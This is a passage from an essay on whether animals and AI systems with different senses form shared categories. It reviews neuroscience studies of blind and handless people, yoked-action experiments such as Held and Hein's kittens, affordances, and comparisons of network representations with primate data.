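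One explanation is inherited wiring. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, suggests in Medical Xpress' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind* (2020) that connections present at birth between the face area and higher-level regions help determine what the area will do. The other is a shared task. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* argues that such areas emerge when a general-purpose architecture organises itself around experience, noting that newborn macaques have no face areas and need experience of faces to develop them. Blind adults have touched faces and heard voices all their lives, so although the scans show that the face area can develop without seeing faces, they leave open whether it needs some other experience of them.

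Experiments that turn pictures into sound suggest that both explanations are partly right. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, adults born blind spent about 12 hours learning to recognise cartoon faces from sounds that preserved their shape and layout. Afterwards, their fusiform gyrus responded more to faces than to scrambled sounds, and more to the faces they had learned than to new ones. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (Plaza, Renier and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar preference. Wiring could explain why the response appeared in that area after so little practice, while the difference between learned and new faces shows an effect of experience.

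Early sight still matters for some categories. *Visual and auditory object representations in ventral visual cortex after restoring sight* (Rączy, Linke and colleagues, 2025) reports brain scans of people who were born with dense cataracts and later gained sight through surgery. Their visual cortex was as selective for scenes as other people's, but much less selective for faces. An area that can learn about faces through touch or sound therefore does not automatically respond to seen faces in the usual way once sight is restored.

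These scans mostly concern broad categories. In Hauptman, Elli and colleagues' *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025), blind and sighted people's similarity judgements differed more for mammals than for places, and most for birds. Yet blind people's brains had distinct activity patterns for animals. So people can use the same brain area for a category and still differ in how similar they judge its members to be.

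### Language as a common source

Blind people can learn about colour only through language, so their agreement with sighted people about it must come from there. Sighted speakers saw that orange is close to red, and their words conveyed enough of these relationships for some blind listeners to reconstruct the colour circle. The speaker and the listener therefore count as little more than one independent learner, much like a vision model and a text model connected by captions.

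This objection only partly applies to the inferences about new objects. Blind participants worked out answers nobody had given them, although they probably learned the theory of what colours are for by talking to people. Animal shapes are a mixed case, because blind people can touch a cat or a toy elephant but depend on others for most of what they know about rhinos.

Shared language is least able to explain the finding about the face area. Participants felt the faces with their own hands, and conversation could not have determined which part of the cortex their brains used. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that the visual cortex of blind people also responds to language and other general mental activity, so thinking the word "face" might add to the response. But that would not explain why faces activate the same place in blind and sighted people. Common ancestry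 would, because both groups inherit the same basic wiring. The finding is therefore poor evidence that unrelated learners would converge.

Other animals have nothing like human language for describing what another animal cannot sense. A honeybee can dance to tell its nestmates the direction and distance of food, but it could not use the dance to teach a bee without ultraviolet receptors which petals reflect ultraviolet. Bees, bats and electric fish all pick out solid objects, and none of them learned to do so from another's description. A text-only language model is at the opposite extreme, because it learns only from descriptions and other writing. Blind people fall between the two, since they can check much of what they are told about shapes and places by touch and sound.

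Studies of deaf children could help separate the influence of language from that of the senses. Some deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, so they grow up with little access to a shared language in their first years, although they see and touch the same things as other children. If these children, before learning a language, sorted objects as hearing children do, descriptions could not explain the match.

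## Whether action shapes categories beyond sensory input

Most people born blind or deaf walk, reach and handle things much as sighted and hearing people do, so shared ways of acting could explain some of the categories they share with everyone else. Bosch and colleagues count an animal's means of acting among the constraints on its representations. The Transmitter's *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?* describes perception as an active process that presents an animal with things it can do.

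The claim that action shapes categories has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, action matters because it changes what an animal senses. For example, an ape that lifts two closed boxes can learn that one is heavier because it feels their weights, which an ape that only looks at them does not. On the strong reading, two learners with exactly the same sensory input would form different categories if they had different bodies or did different things. Only the strong reading makes action a source of disagreement separate from differences between the senses.

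### Giving two learners the same input

Ordinary comparisons between species cannot test the strong claim that action shapes categories even when sensory input is the same. A bat and a mouse can do different things in a cave, but they also see and hear it from different places. A *yoked* design removes this problem. One learner moves freely, and a second receives the same input without controlling it. If the two still form different categories, the input cannot be the reason.

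Even with the same input, the two learners do not know the same things. Suppose a ball moves *o* degrees to the right while the eye turns *e* degrees to the right. For small movements, the ball's position relative to the direction of gaze changes by

$$r = o - e$$

If *r* is −2, the ball may have moved left while the eye stayed still, or the eye may have turned right while the ball stayed still. A learner that turned its own eye has an internal record of the command, which physiologists call an *efference copy*, and can use it to calculate the ball's motion, *o* = *r* + *e*. A yoked learner that receives only the images cannot tell the two cases apart.

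This difference affects what people see. In 2003 Mark Wexler showed people ambiguous patterns of visual motion while they moved their own heads, while an experimenter moved them, and while they moved themselves by hand in a wheelchair. They saw the same pattern differently when they moved their own heads than in the other two conditions. The experiment tested how people perceive space and motion, so it does not show that they would also sort objects differently.

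### Affordances

In *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), James J. Gibson used his own term, "affordance", for what the environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal and rigid enough for its weight. A pond therefore supports a water bug but not a horse. A surface at knee height also affords sitting, but knee height differs between a child and an adult.

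Gibson's example of grasping shows how a body could set the boundary of a category. A hand can grasp an object only if its opposite sides are closer together than the span of the hand. Suppose two learners have identical eyes but hands of different sizes:

| Width of cube | Hand with an 8-inch span | Hand with a 5-inch span |
|---|---|---|
| 2 inches | Graspable | Graspable |
| 4 inches | Graspable | Graspable |
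| 6 inches | Graspable | Not graspable |
| 10 inches | Not graspable | Not graspable |

The learner with the smaller hand groups the 6-inch cube with the 10-inch one, although it is closer in width to the 4-inch cube. The two learners may still agree on how far apart all the widths are, in which case they would have the same similarity space for size but draw a boundary through it in different places. The body would have a deeper effect if the learner with the smaller hand came to see the 4-inch and 6-inch cubes as less alike than the 6-inch and 10-inch ones.

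Gibson held that all animals share one environment, rather than each species living in a private world, and that affordances are real facts about how an animal fits into that environment. An adult can see that a low step would make a good seat for a child, so a learner can work out affordances for bodies other than its own. A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could accept this and say that capable learners represent the same heights and widths, then apply different limits to them.

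Gibson would have resisted that reply, because he thought that people, from infancy, normally notice what an object affords before they notice its separate qualities. But he distinguished perceiving an affordance from classifying an object. A stone can serve as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and a person can see all these uses without assigning the stone to one fixed class. His theory therefore predicts that animals with different bodies will notice different uses, but it makes no clear prediction about whether they will group objects differently in general.

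### Perception as knowledge of how input changes

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, give action a larger role. They imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the *Titanic* after a monster has mixed up the cables. The engineers can no longer interpret the lights and dials, but by pressing buttons and observing what changes, they can work out which signals come from the cameras and which from the robot arms.

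O'Regan and Noë think that nothing about a nerve signal by itself marks it as visual. They argue that vision differs from hearing in its *sensorimotor contingencies*, the rules by which input changes when the perceiver moves. Turning the eyes shifts the image on the retina, and closing them removes it, but neither has these effects on sound. Moving the head towards the source of a sound mainly makes it louder. On this account, seeing is exploring the world with a practical grasp of these rules.

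One of the theory's examples supports convergence between animals with different bodies, although the theory might seem to imply that they must perceive different worlds. When an eye moves along a very long straight line, the line's image falls on the same receptors before and after the movement. Scrambling the optic nerve would not alter this, because an unchanging pattern is still unchanging once it is scrambled. Two learners with very different eyes could therefore discover straightness by making the same movement. A yoked viewer who received the same unchanging image but no information about the movement could not tell whether the eye had moved.

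Action can thus help learners with different senses form similar categories, if they can make similar movements. O'Regan and Noë note that touch and sight follow different rules, since a hand can surround an object while an eye sees it from only one side at a time. But both senses can be used to explore shape, size and texture, and O'Regan and Noë expect the rules for these properties to be closely linked across the two.

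### Two kittens in a carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein carried out the best-known yoked experiment in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements carried the other, which was kept from walking but received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a *visual cliff*, which has a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides, while the passive kittens showed no sign of doing so.

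Passive transport may have made the kittens generally reluctant to respond. In 1970 Hein and his colleagues tested this by letting a kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while the apparatus carried it. The kitten later succeeded on the cliff with the first eye and failed with the second, whereas a general reluctance to respond would have affected both.

The original result proved hard to replicate, and Richard Walk and his colleagues proposed in 1988 that the passive kittens had paid less attention. In their experiment, some kittens watched toy cars race around a track. Others could drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned, without walking, to distinguish depth on the cliff, unlike kittens that had similar exposure to light but less reason to attend to it. The kittens that watched toy cars matter more here because they had no control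 over their own transport. Attention could also explain the experiment with separate eyes, if a kitten pays less attention while a machine is carrying it.

Whichever explanation is right, the carousel is weak evidence about categories. The cliff tests whether a kitten uses depth to guide its steps. A passive kitten might see that the two sides differ without having learned to avoid stepping off a drop. Rewarding kittens for turning their heads towards the deeper of two surfaces would have been a better test of whether they could tell the surfaces apart. The two kittens' sensory input also matched only in vision, since a walking kitten feels the floor and the movement of its legs.

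### Hands and tools in the visual cortex

Part of the visual cortex seems to reflect the fact that people use hands and tools together, even though the two look very different and only hands are part of a living body. In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) scanned 18 people as they viewed faces, bodies, hands, tools, other objects that a person can pick up, and objects too large to handle. They measured the overlap between the areas that responded most strongly to each category, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the smaller area lies entirely inside the larger).

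On the outer side of the left visual cortex, the areas for hands and tools had an overlap of 0.45. The area for other graspable objects was entirely within the area for tools, and objects too large to handle produced no significant response there. On the underside of the cortex, no area for a body part overlapped with one for an object. One region of a person's brain can therefore group pictures by use while another groups the same pictures by whether they show something living, so asking for a single similarity space for the whole brain is misleading.

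Cortinovis and colleagues showed the same pictures to networks designed to place similar units near each other, as the cortex does. The networks had learned by contrastive training and had never acted. Units that responded to one body part tended to respond to others, and the same was true of objects. But responses to body parts were almost unrelated to responses to objects. Their overlap score was 0.51, on a different scale where 0.5 is chance. The networks had no counterpart to the shared area for hands and tools.

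A learner may not need hands to connect hands with tools. Hands and tools often appear together when people work, so by Huh and colleagues' argument from co-occurrence, a network that watched enough people working could learn the connection passively. A network that learns mainly from separate pictures of objects has little opportunity to learn it.

People born without hands provide a more direct test. Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2017), in *Sensorimotor-independent development of hands and tools selectivity in the visual cortex*, scanned five such people while they viewed hands, feet, tools and large objects. Four of the five had the usual overlap between hands and tools, according to Harvard Gazette's *How the brain handles tools* (2017), even though they had never used a tool with a hand or seen hands of their own. The researchers attribute the overlap largely to evolved brain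 organisation.

The sample is small, and the participants had experience of tools, because they used them with their feet and had watched other people use them by hand. Technology Networks' *How People Born Without Hands Reveal Brain Flexibility* describes later work in which some brain regions responded to the type of action, whether a hand or a foot performed it. The primary motor cortex, which maps the body closely, had not reorganised for using tools with the feet, even after a lifetime of practice. The overlap may therefore depend on using tools in some way, but it does not depend on using them with hands.

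Behavioural studies suggest the same. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reviews evidence that people born without hands understand and remember hand actions about as well as others do, and that their eyes move ahead to the goal of an action they are watching. However, one study found that they had worse short-term memory for actions, so experience of making a movement may help people keep its details in mind. The review concludes that people can understand actions without simulating them in their own motor system. It adds that these studies cannot rule out a role for visual experience, since the participants had seen the same actions many times.

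### Ways of moving through a scene

In *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior*, Bartnik and colleagues (2025) compared people's judgements about six ways of moving through a scene, such as swimming in a lake or climbing a cliff, with brain scans and with the internal states of neural networks. The judgements sorted indoor and outdoor photographs into distinct clusters, and describing the judgements took at least three dimensions.

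Using RSA, the researchers found that areas of the visual cortex that respond to scenes also represented these possibilities for movement. The match did not depend on the objects, materials or kind of scene in the photographs. It also did not depend on what participants were doing in the scanner, so people seem to register ways of moving even when they have no use for them.

Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes matched human judgements and brain responses less well for movement than for objects. Training networks directly on labels for ways of moving brought them closer to human judgements, as did using language representations that focused on affordances, but no network fully captured the human pattern. The improvement shows that a network can learn some of this structure from people's descriptions without having a body. The remaining gap could come from a lack of action, but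 also from too few labels or an unsuitable design.

An earlier paper, *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* (Bonner and Epstein, 2018), examined a brain region whose activity indicates where a person can and cannot move in the immediate surroundings. A network trained only to classify scenes predicted this region's responses well. The two results are compatible because they concern different information. The layout of walls and openings largely determines where a path leads, whereas the choice between walking, swimming and climbing also depends on what the surfaces are made of and what a body can do.

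Neither study varied the body. A stronger test would compare people who view the same photographs but move differently, such as people who have always used wheelchairs and people who walk. If both judgements and brain responses show that stairs resemble a ramp for the walkers but a wall for the wheelchair users, their ways of moving have probably affected the similarity space. Even then, years of different movement would have given the two groups different visual experience.

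### Machines that act and machines that watch

With neural networks, researchers can do what Held and Hein could only approximate. They can record every image that an acting network receives and give the recording to a second network of the same design. They can also decide whether the second network receives the actor's commands:

| What the passive network receives | What could explain a remaining difference |
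|---|---|
| Images only | Knowledge of the commands, the goal of training or the starting weights |
| Images and commands | The goal of training or the starting weights |
| Images, commands and rewards, with the same goal | The starting weights and how they affect learning from another's choices |

If the two networks also start with the same weights and make the same updates, they must end up identical. Acting therefore affects a network's representations only through the data, the commands and the training signal. The strong claim about action is false for such a learner if "the same input" includes all three, and can be true only if it means the images alone.

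Viviane Clay and colleagues (2021) compared an agent that explored a simulated 3D environment with networks trained passively on images from it. The agent received no labels and only rare rewards, yet it learned stable representations of things that mattered for its actions, such as doors. Its activity was also sparse, with only a small share of its units responding at a time. But the agent and the passive networks had different training goals. A network that has to reconstruct an image must keep the wallpaper pattern, while an agent looking for a way out can ignore it. The comparison is therefore clearer evidence that goals shape representations than that acting does.

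Georg Ostrovski and colleagues ran a closer analogue of the carousel experiment in 2021. They trained pairs of networks to play video games from the same stream of images, actions and rewards, but only one network in each pair chose the actions. The passive network had the same design and goal but different starting weights, and it usually played much worse. It could overestimate the value of a move that the active network seldom made, and it could not try the move to discover the mistake. This is strong evidence that acting helps a learner correct itself. But a game score measures choices, so a passive network could play badly and still group the images in much the same way as the active one.

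A robot's own movements can also carry information about objects. In work from the 1990s, a wheeled robot told large objects from small ones by how fast it turned while circling them. A robot moving at speed *v* around a circle of radius *R* turns at a rate of

$$\omega = \frac{v}{R}$$

A robot that moves at 10 centimetres a second turns at 2 radians a second around a circle with a radius of 5 centimetres, and at 0.5 radians a second around one with a radius of 20 centimetres. A robot that moves twice as fast turns at 4 and 1 radians a second. The two robots encode size differently but rank the objects in the same order, so the difference in how they move doesn't change the category here. A camera could also provide that order.

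Robot developers now often start with a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text, and train it further to produce motor commands. This offers only a limited test of what action adds, because much of the training consists of imitating recordings of a person controlling the robot. During that stage, the model's own choices do not affect the input it receives, so it resembles a passive learner with access to someone else's commands.

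Any change in the model's representations could also come from the new footage, which shows grippers, tables and kitchen objects from unusual angles. To isolate the effect of the commands, researchers would have to train a second copy of the model to describe the same footage in words. They would also need to check whether either copy had merely lost distinctions it no longer used, such as those between dog breeds. Such a loss would change the model's similarity space without showing that it had learned to represent things in terms of action.

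### What competence at many goals requires

A theoretical result from 2025 seems to favour convergence among learners that act. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned a predictive model of it. In their proof, they extract the model from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose a robot pushes a cup, and each push has a probability of 0.3 of knocking it over. An examiner lets the robot choose between two goals for the next ten pushes, with someone setting the cup upright each time. One goal is that the cup falls at most *k* times, and the other is that it falls more than *k* times. A competent robot chooses the goal that is more likely to succeed:

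| *k* | Probability of at most *k* falls | Goal that the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | More than 2 falls |
| 3 | 0.65 | At most 3 falls |

The robot's choice switches between 2 and 3, so the examiner can infer that the probability of a fall is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes, the same method narrows the range to between about 0.296 and 0.306. By repeating this for every action and situation, the examiner can recover the probabilities that govern the whole environment. These estimates are more precise when the goals are longer and the agent makes fewer mistakes. An agent that optimizes only for the next step need not have a model of these probabilities.

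The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the full state of the environment and that the states are fixed in advance, but two animals might divide the world into states differently. A bee and a bat that met the theorem's conditions would both have accurate models of what follows from their own actions, but each model would use the distinctions that the animal could sense. The bat's model would also cover actions that a bee cannot perform.

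Even two agents with the same senses and actions need only agree on what will happen. They could encode that knowledge differently, with different distances between their representations of situations, and still make identical choices. The theorem also does not require learning by acting, so an agent that acquired its abilities by watching others would need an equally good model. The result strengthens the case that versatile learners must capture how their environment works, as Berke and colleagues argued for animals with changing goals. But it does not establish that these learners will share categories.

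### Necessity, boundaries and speed

None of these experiments identifies a category that a learner can acquire only by acting. There is good evidence that action is unnecessary for hands and tools, because most of the people born without hands had the usual organisation. The evidence is weaker for depth, because even the kittens that watched toy cars could move their heads. Some supporters of action-based theories also count directing attention as action. By that definition, almost any successful learner has acted, and no experiment on animals could show that action is unnecessary.

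Action probably changes some category boundaries. Karen Adolph's studies of infants found that babies who had learned to avoid risky drops while crawling did not automatically avoid them when they first began to walk. This fits Gibson's idea that an animal measures surfaces against its own body and abilities. The studies do not isolate the effect of action as a yoked test would, because a walking baby also sees the drop from higher up. The effect is most plausible for categories that concern what a body can do, such as "graspable" and "climbable". There is much less reason to expect it for "round" or "three", which do not depend on the body's size or abilities.

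The best evidence that action matters concerns how quickly and reliably people and animals learn. In 1958 Held and Hein asked people to mark the corners of a square while looking through a prism that shifted everything sideways. People corrected the error after moving their own hand in view, but not after an experimenter had moved it for them. Several later studies found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. By the late 1970s most researchers in the field had concluded that self-produced movement helps people adapt but is not essential. Similarly, kittens that had at first been carried passively could learn to extend a paw towards an approaching surface once they were free to walk, but they needed more hours of practice than kittens that had walked from the start.

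## Where the comparison between animals and AI systems fails

The expectation that AI systems will share abstractions because animals do is an argument by analogy:

1. Animals have different sensors, yet many of them share some categories.
2. AI systems also have different sensors.
3. Therefore, AI systems will also share some categories.

Even if animals with different senses share categories, AI systems with different sensors may not share them, because something other than the difference in sensors makes the animals agree. Brass and wooden clocks may show the same time because people set them all by one signal. A plastic clock will match them only if somebody sets it by that signal too. The argument therefore needs the further premise that whatever makes animals share categories also acts on AI systems.

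If different animals represent the world in similar ways, the structure of the world could be the cause, and AI systems face that structure too, as far as their data record it. But the cause could also be common ancestry, similar bodies or similar needs. Most AI systems have none of these, although shared data and human language could make their representations similar for other reasons. Four other differences affect the comparison: how researchers measure agreement, who chooses the categories, what a learner starts with, and how much information it can keep.

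### Behaviour and internal geometry

Most of the animal evidence consists of choices that animals make after training, while most of the AI evidence consists of distances between internal vectors. A small network shows how the two can come apart. It receives two numbers, multiplies them by internal weights $q_1$ and $q_2$, and then divides by the same weights, so that its output always equals its input:

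$$h = (q_1 x_1,\; q_2 x_2), \qquad y = \left(\frac{h_1}{q_1},\; \frac{h_2}{q_2}\right) = (x_1, x_2)$$

Suppose item P has the values (0, 0), Q has (1, 0) and R has (0, 2). If both weights are 1, P's internal vector lies 1 from Q's and 2 from R's. If $q_1$ is 4 instead, P's vector lies 4 from Q's and 2 from R's, so P's nearest neighbour changes from Q to R. The two networks give the same answer to every input but have different similarity spaces.

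Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much the internal vectors of a linear network with two layers of weights can change without changing any of its outputs on the training data. For example, they could arrange the vectors for a set of items in the shape of an elephant. In a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits, they reshaped the internal activity into a picture of two elephants while keeping every predicted label on the training set the same. Two networks with identical internal vectors can also produce different outputs from them.

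Good performance on new data does not remove this freedom, and neither does tolerance of noisy inputs. Braun and colleagues found that tolerance of noise in the weights does. Large internal signals magnify errors in the outgoing weights, and large outgoing weights magnify errors in the internal signals. In the small network, with the noise levels that Braun and colleagues assume, the resulting error for each input number is proportional to

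$$q^2 s + \frac{1}{q^2}$$

plus a constant, where *s* is the sum of that number's squared values over all the items. The error is smallest when $q^2 = 1/\sqrt{s}$, which puts P at a distance of 1 from Q and about 1.4 from R. Every network tuned to resist this noise would therefore agree that Q is closer. Connections between neurons fluctuate in strength, so brains may face such pressure, and training methods that keep weights small may have a similar effect on artificial networks.

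Different choices reveal more about representations than matching choices do. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, explains that if two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that models that behave alike may have discarded different details their task did not require.

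Two species can learn the same task but solve it differently. Schnell, Leemans and colleagues (2023), in *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans*, taught 11 rats and 45 people to choose a concave object with three aligned spheres over a convex one with misaligned spheres. Both species could then recognise the target in new positions, sizes and lighting, though people were right 94 per cent of the time and rats 62 per cent. But the image pairs that rats found hard were mostly not the ones people found hard. The correlation in difficulty between the two species was 0.18, while the highest the reliability of the data would have allowed was about 0.60. Brightness partly explained the rats' choices.

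Related species can agree much more closely. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports that performance on individual images correlated at 0.73 between marmosets and people, and at 0.77 between macaques and people. The tasks differed from the one given to rats, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the rat results.

Researchers can compare animals and networks in the same way by checking whether they make mistakes on the same images. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* describes a measure called error consistency:

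$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 90 per cent of the time would match on 82 per cent of images by chance. If they match on 91 per cent, κ is 0.5. Earlier work with this measure found that people and networks often erred on different images.

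Models may also come to behave more like animals without their internal activity becoming similar to the same degree. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 vision models and compared them with primates, on a scale where 1 is the best score the data allow. With more computation, the models' patterns of confusion between objects kept moving towards those of primates, while the match with neural activity levelled off at about 0.48. The curve for behaviour eventually reaches 1, but halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computation.

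The evidence from animals therefore gives some reason to expect AI systems to sort things in similar ways, but much less reason to expect their similarity spaces to match. The analogy makes such a match look more likely than it is.

### Categories that people chose

Pigeons have learned to tell cubist paintings from impressionist ones, and benign breast tissue from malignant. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* lists these and other feats, and concludes that the ability to categorise hardly depends on what the categories contain. A pigeon's success with cubism therefore mainly shows that it learns flexibly from reward.

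Rewards can also create a category. *Mechanisms of object recognition* (Soto and Wasserman, 2014) reviews experiments in which pigeons learned to give the same response to two kinds of object that looked quite different. When the birds then learned something new about one kind, they applied it to the other.

Pigeons nevertheless have grouping tendencies of their own. They can learn *pseudocategories*, which mix photographs of different kinds of object at random, but more slowly than real categories. In a stricter test, researchers split the photographs in each of two categories between two response keys, for four keys in all. A bird that guessed would be right 25 per cent of the time, and a bird that knew only which two keys went with each category would be right 50 per cent of the time. To do better, it had to learn the correct key for each photograph. The pigeons learned the categories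 first and the individual photographs only later. In a related task, they initially pecked at unrewarded objects as often as at rewarded ones from the same category. The rewards in these tests worked against grouping by category, so the tendency must have come from the birds themselves.

The category an animal learns can differ from the one the experimenter has in mind. In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) trained 20 honeybees to choose displays with more shapes or with fewer. With new shapes, the bees followed the rule in 71 per cent of their choices. When the displays had equal numbers of shapes but differed in total edge length, overall extent and fineness of pattern, the bees followed these other cues about two-thirds of the time. When the cues conflicted with number, the bees followed the cues in 63 per cent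 of their choices. A model with nine neurons, which used fineness of pattern and had no representation of number, reproduced results that other researchers had taken as evidence of counting.

*An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* maintains that bees do extract number. Bees saw the same new number on the left and on the right, and their preferred side depended on the number they had learned. This rules out any cue that differs between the two sides. Bees could still behave this way by tracking another quantity that rose with number, so the conclusion depends on how well the displays controlled for such quantities.

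AI developers impose categories too, by choosing training objectives and by keeping the models that do well on benchmarks. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the training objective strongly affects whether two models that represent one set of images similarly also represent other sets similarly. Bosch and colleagues point out that developers design even label-free methods to produce representations useful for human tasks. *Position* (2026) reports that DINO models, which learn from images without labels, classify objects better with more training pictures centred on objects, but do worse when the pictures are more generic. The drop may partly reflect the test, which scores models on naming the main object in a picture.

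Many developers impose similar categories on their AI systems by rewarding similar things, whereas nobody rewards wild bees and bats for forming the same categories. Agreement among AI systems is therefore more likely than the animal case suggests, and it is weaker evidence about the world. Researchers could adapt the pigeon test by training networks on labels that cut across natural categories, then checking whether the networks still confuse objects of the same kind early in training.

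### What a learner starts with

Evolution gives an animal much of its similarity space before it learns anything, whereas a network's similarity space comes mostly from training. Training an animal may therefore only teach it which parts of that space to use. Soto and Wasserman describe evidence for this in pigeons, where category training seems to change which visual signals guide the bird's choices but leave the visual representations much the same.

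The amount of training also differs greatly. The honeybees in the number experiment needed 41 choices on average to learn their rule. Gokce and Schrimpf trained most of their networks on 100 passes through the images, or more than 100 million presentations for the full ImageNet collection. These numbers exaggerate the gap, because a bee has been using its eyes since it emerged and evolution shaped its brain.

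Like animals, networks do not start completely blank. Gokce and Schrimpf found that two families of networks matched primate neural activity fairly well before any training. These networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, a design that suits images. Other families started with lower scores and needed more training images, but with enough data all the families reached similar scores. Large training sets may therefore remove the effect of different starting points, which would make convergence more likely among networks than among animals. But Conwell and colleagues found that networks can match brains equally well and still differ from each other.

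How a network arrives at a solution can have a lasting effect on its internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that calculate the colour of each pixel from its position, so each network's entire output is one picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly selecting ones they liked. The researchers trained another network by standard methods to draw the same skull. The bred network had well-organised internal parts, while the trained one had split related information into disconnected pieces.

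This example shows that two systems can produce identical results and still differ internally because they developed differently. It does not show that evolution produces better representations than learning. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to produce the same disorder when they optimize for one fixed target. The example is also tiny, and large models learn from far more than one picture.

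Some philosophers think a learner's history also determines what its internal states represent. Landau and Keren discuss Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. If natural selection alone gives states their content, Swampman's brain represents nothing, and neither does a neural network. In Nicholas Shea's theory, states can acquire content through learning and successful use. On his view, a bee and a network could represent the same thing even though only the bee evolved.

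Networks with different starting points can still develop similar representations if they train on plenty of shared data. But where data are sparse or differ between systems, networks have no inherited similarity space to keep their representations close.

### Capacity and cost

Animals have to discard most of what they sense because processing it takes energy and time. Brains also have limits on their wiring. Bosch and colleagues note that many vision networks copy the same weights to every part of the image, which a brain cannot do. Two animals that can keep only a little information and need to avoid collisions will probably both keep information about solid obstacles, whereas large models can keep that and much more.

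Extra capacity can lower an alignment score without removing the shared abstraction. Two systems that represent only whether an object is solid have a CKA score of 1. If one adds colour and the other adds an unrelated feature, such as the texture of echoes, the score can fall to 0.5, although both still represent solidity as before.

Huh and colleagues would reply that large networks still tend towards simple solutions, and that this tendency substitutes for scarcity. A larger system can also learn shared features that a smaller one would miss. The evidence from comparisons with primates is mixed. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) describes research in which vision networks became worse at predicting how similar things look to people, even as they captured many other aspects of primate behaviour better. Gokce and Schrimpf found that adding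 training images improved the match with neural activity more than enlarging the models did, but both improvements levelled off.

These results make it less likely that larger models will come to share the similarity spaces of animals. Large models may still agree with one another, because models trained on similar data with similar objectives may keep the same extra details.

### Which claims about AI the animal record supports

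| Claim about AI systems | Bearing of the animal record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very different sensors can each provide enough information to identify solid objects | Supports it | Bees, electric fish, dolphins and bats do this through touch, electric fields or echoes |
| Systems will differ on properties that only some of their sensors detect | Supports it | Hummingbirds distinguish lights that look the same to people |
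| Systems that sort things alike may still disagree about which things are most similar | Supports it | Rats and people learned the same object but found different images hard |
| Systems with different sensors will agree in detail about shape or number | Leaves it open | Most tests across senses used very few shapes, and tests of number used mainly sight |
| A system with only a short-range sensor will develop the same map of space as one with vision | Leaves it open | The bats that navigated by echoes had grown up with working eyes |
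| A system without inherited biases or human data will learn to divide the world into solid objects | Leaves it open | Every animal starts with a brain that evolution has shaped |
| Agreement will keep growing as models gain capacity and data | Cannot address it | No animal experiment varies brain size and experience over a comparable range |
| Networks trained on different sensors will have matching internal vectors | Cannot address it | The evidence across senses comes mainly from behaviour, which many internal arrangements can produce |
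| Current models agree because of the world and not because of human labels and benchmarks | Cannot address it | Only experiments that change the models' data and objectives can separate these causes |
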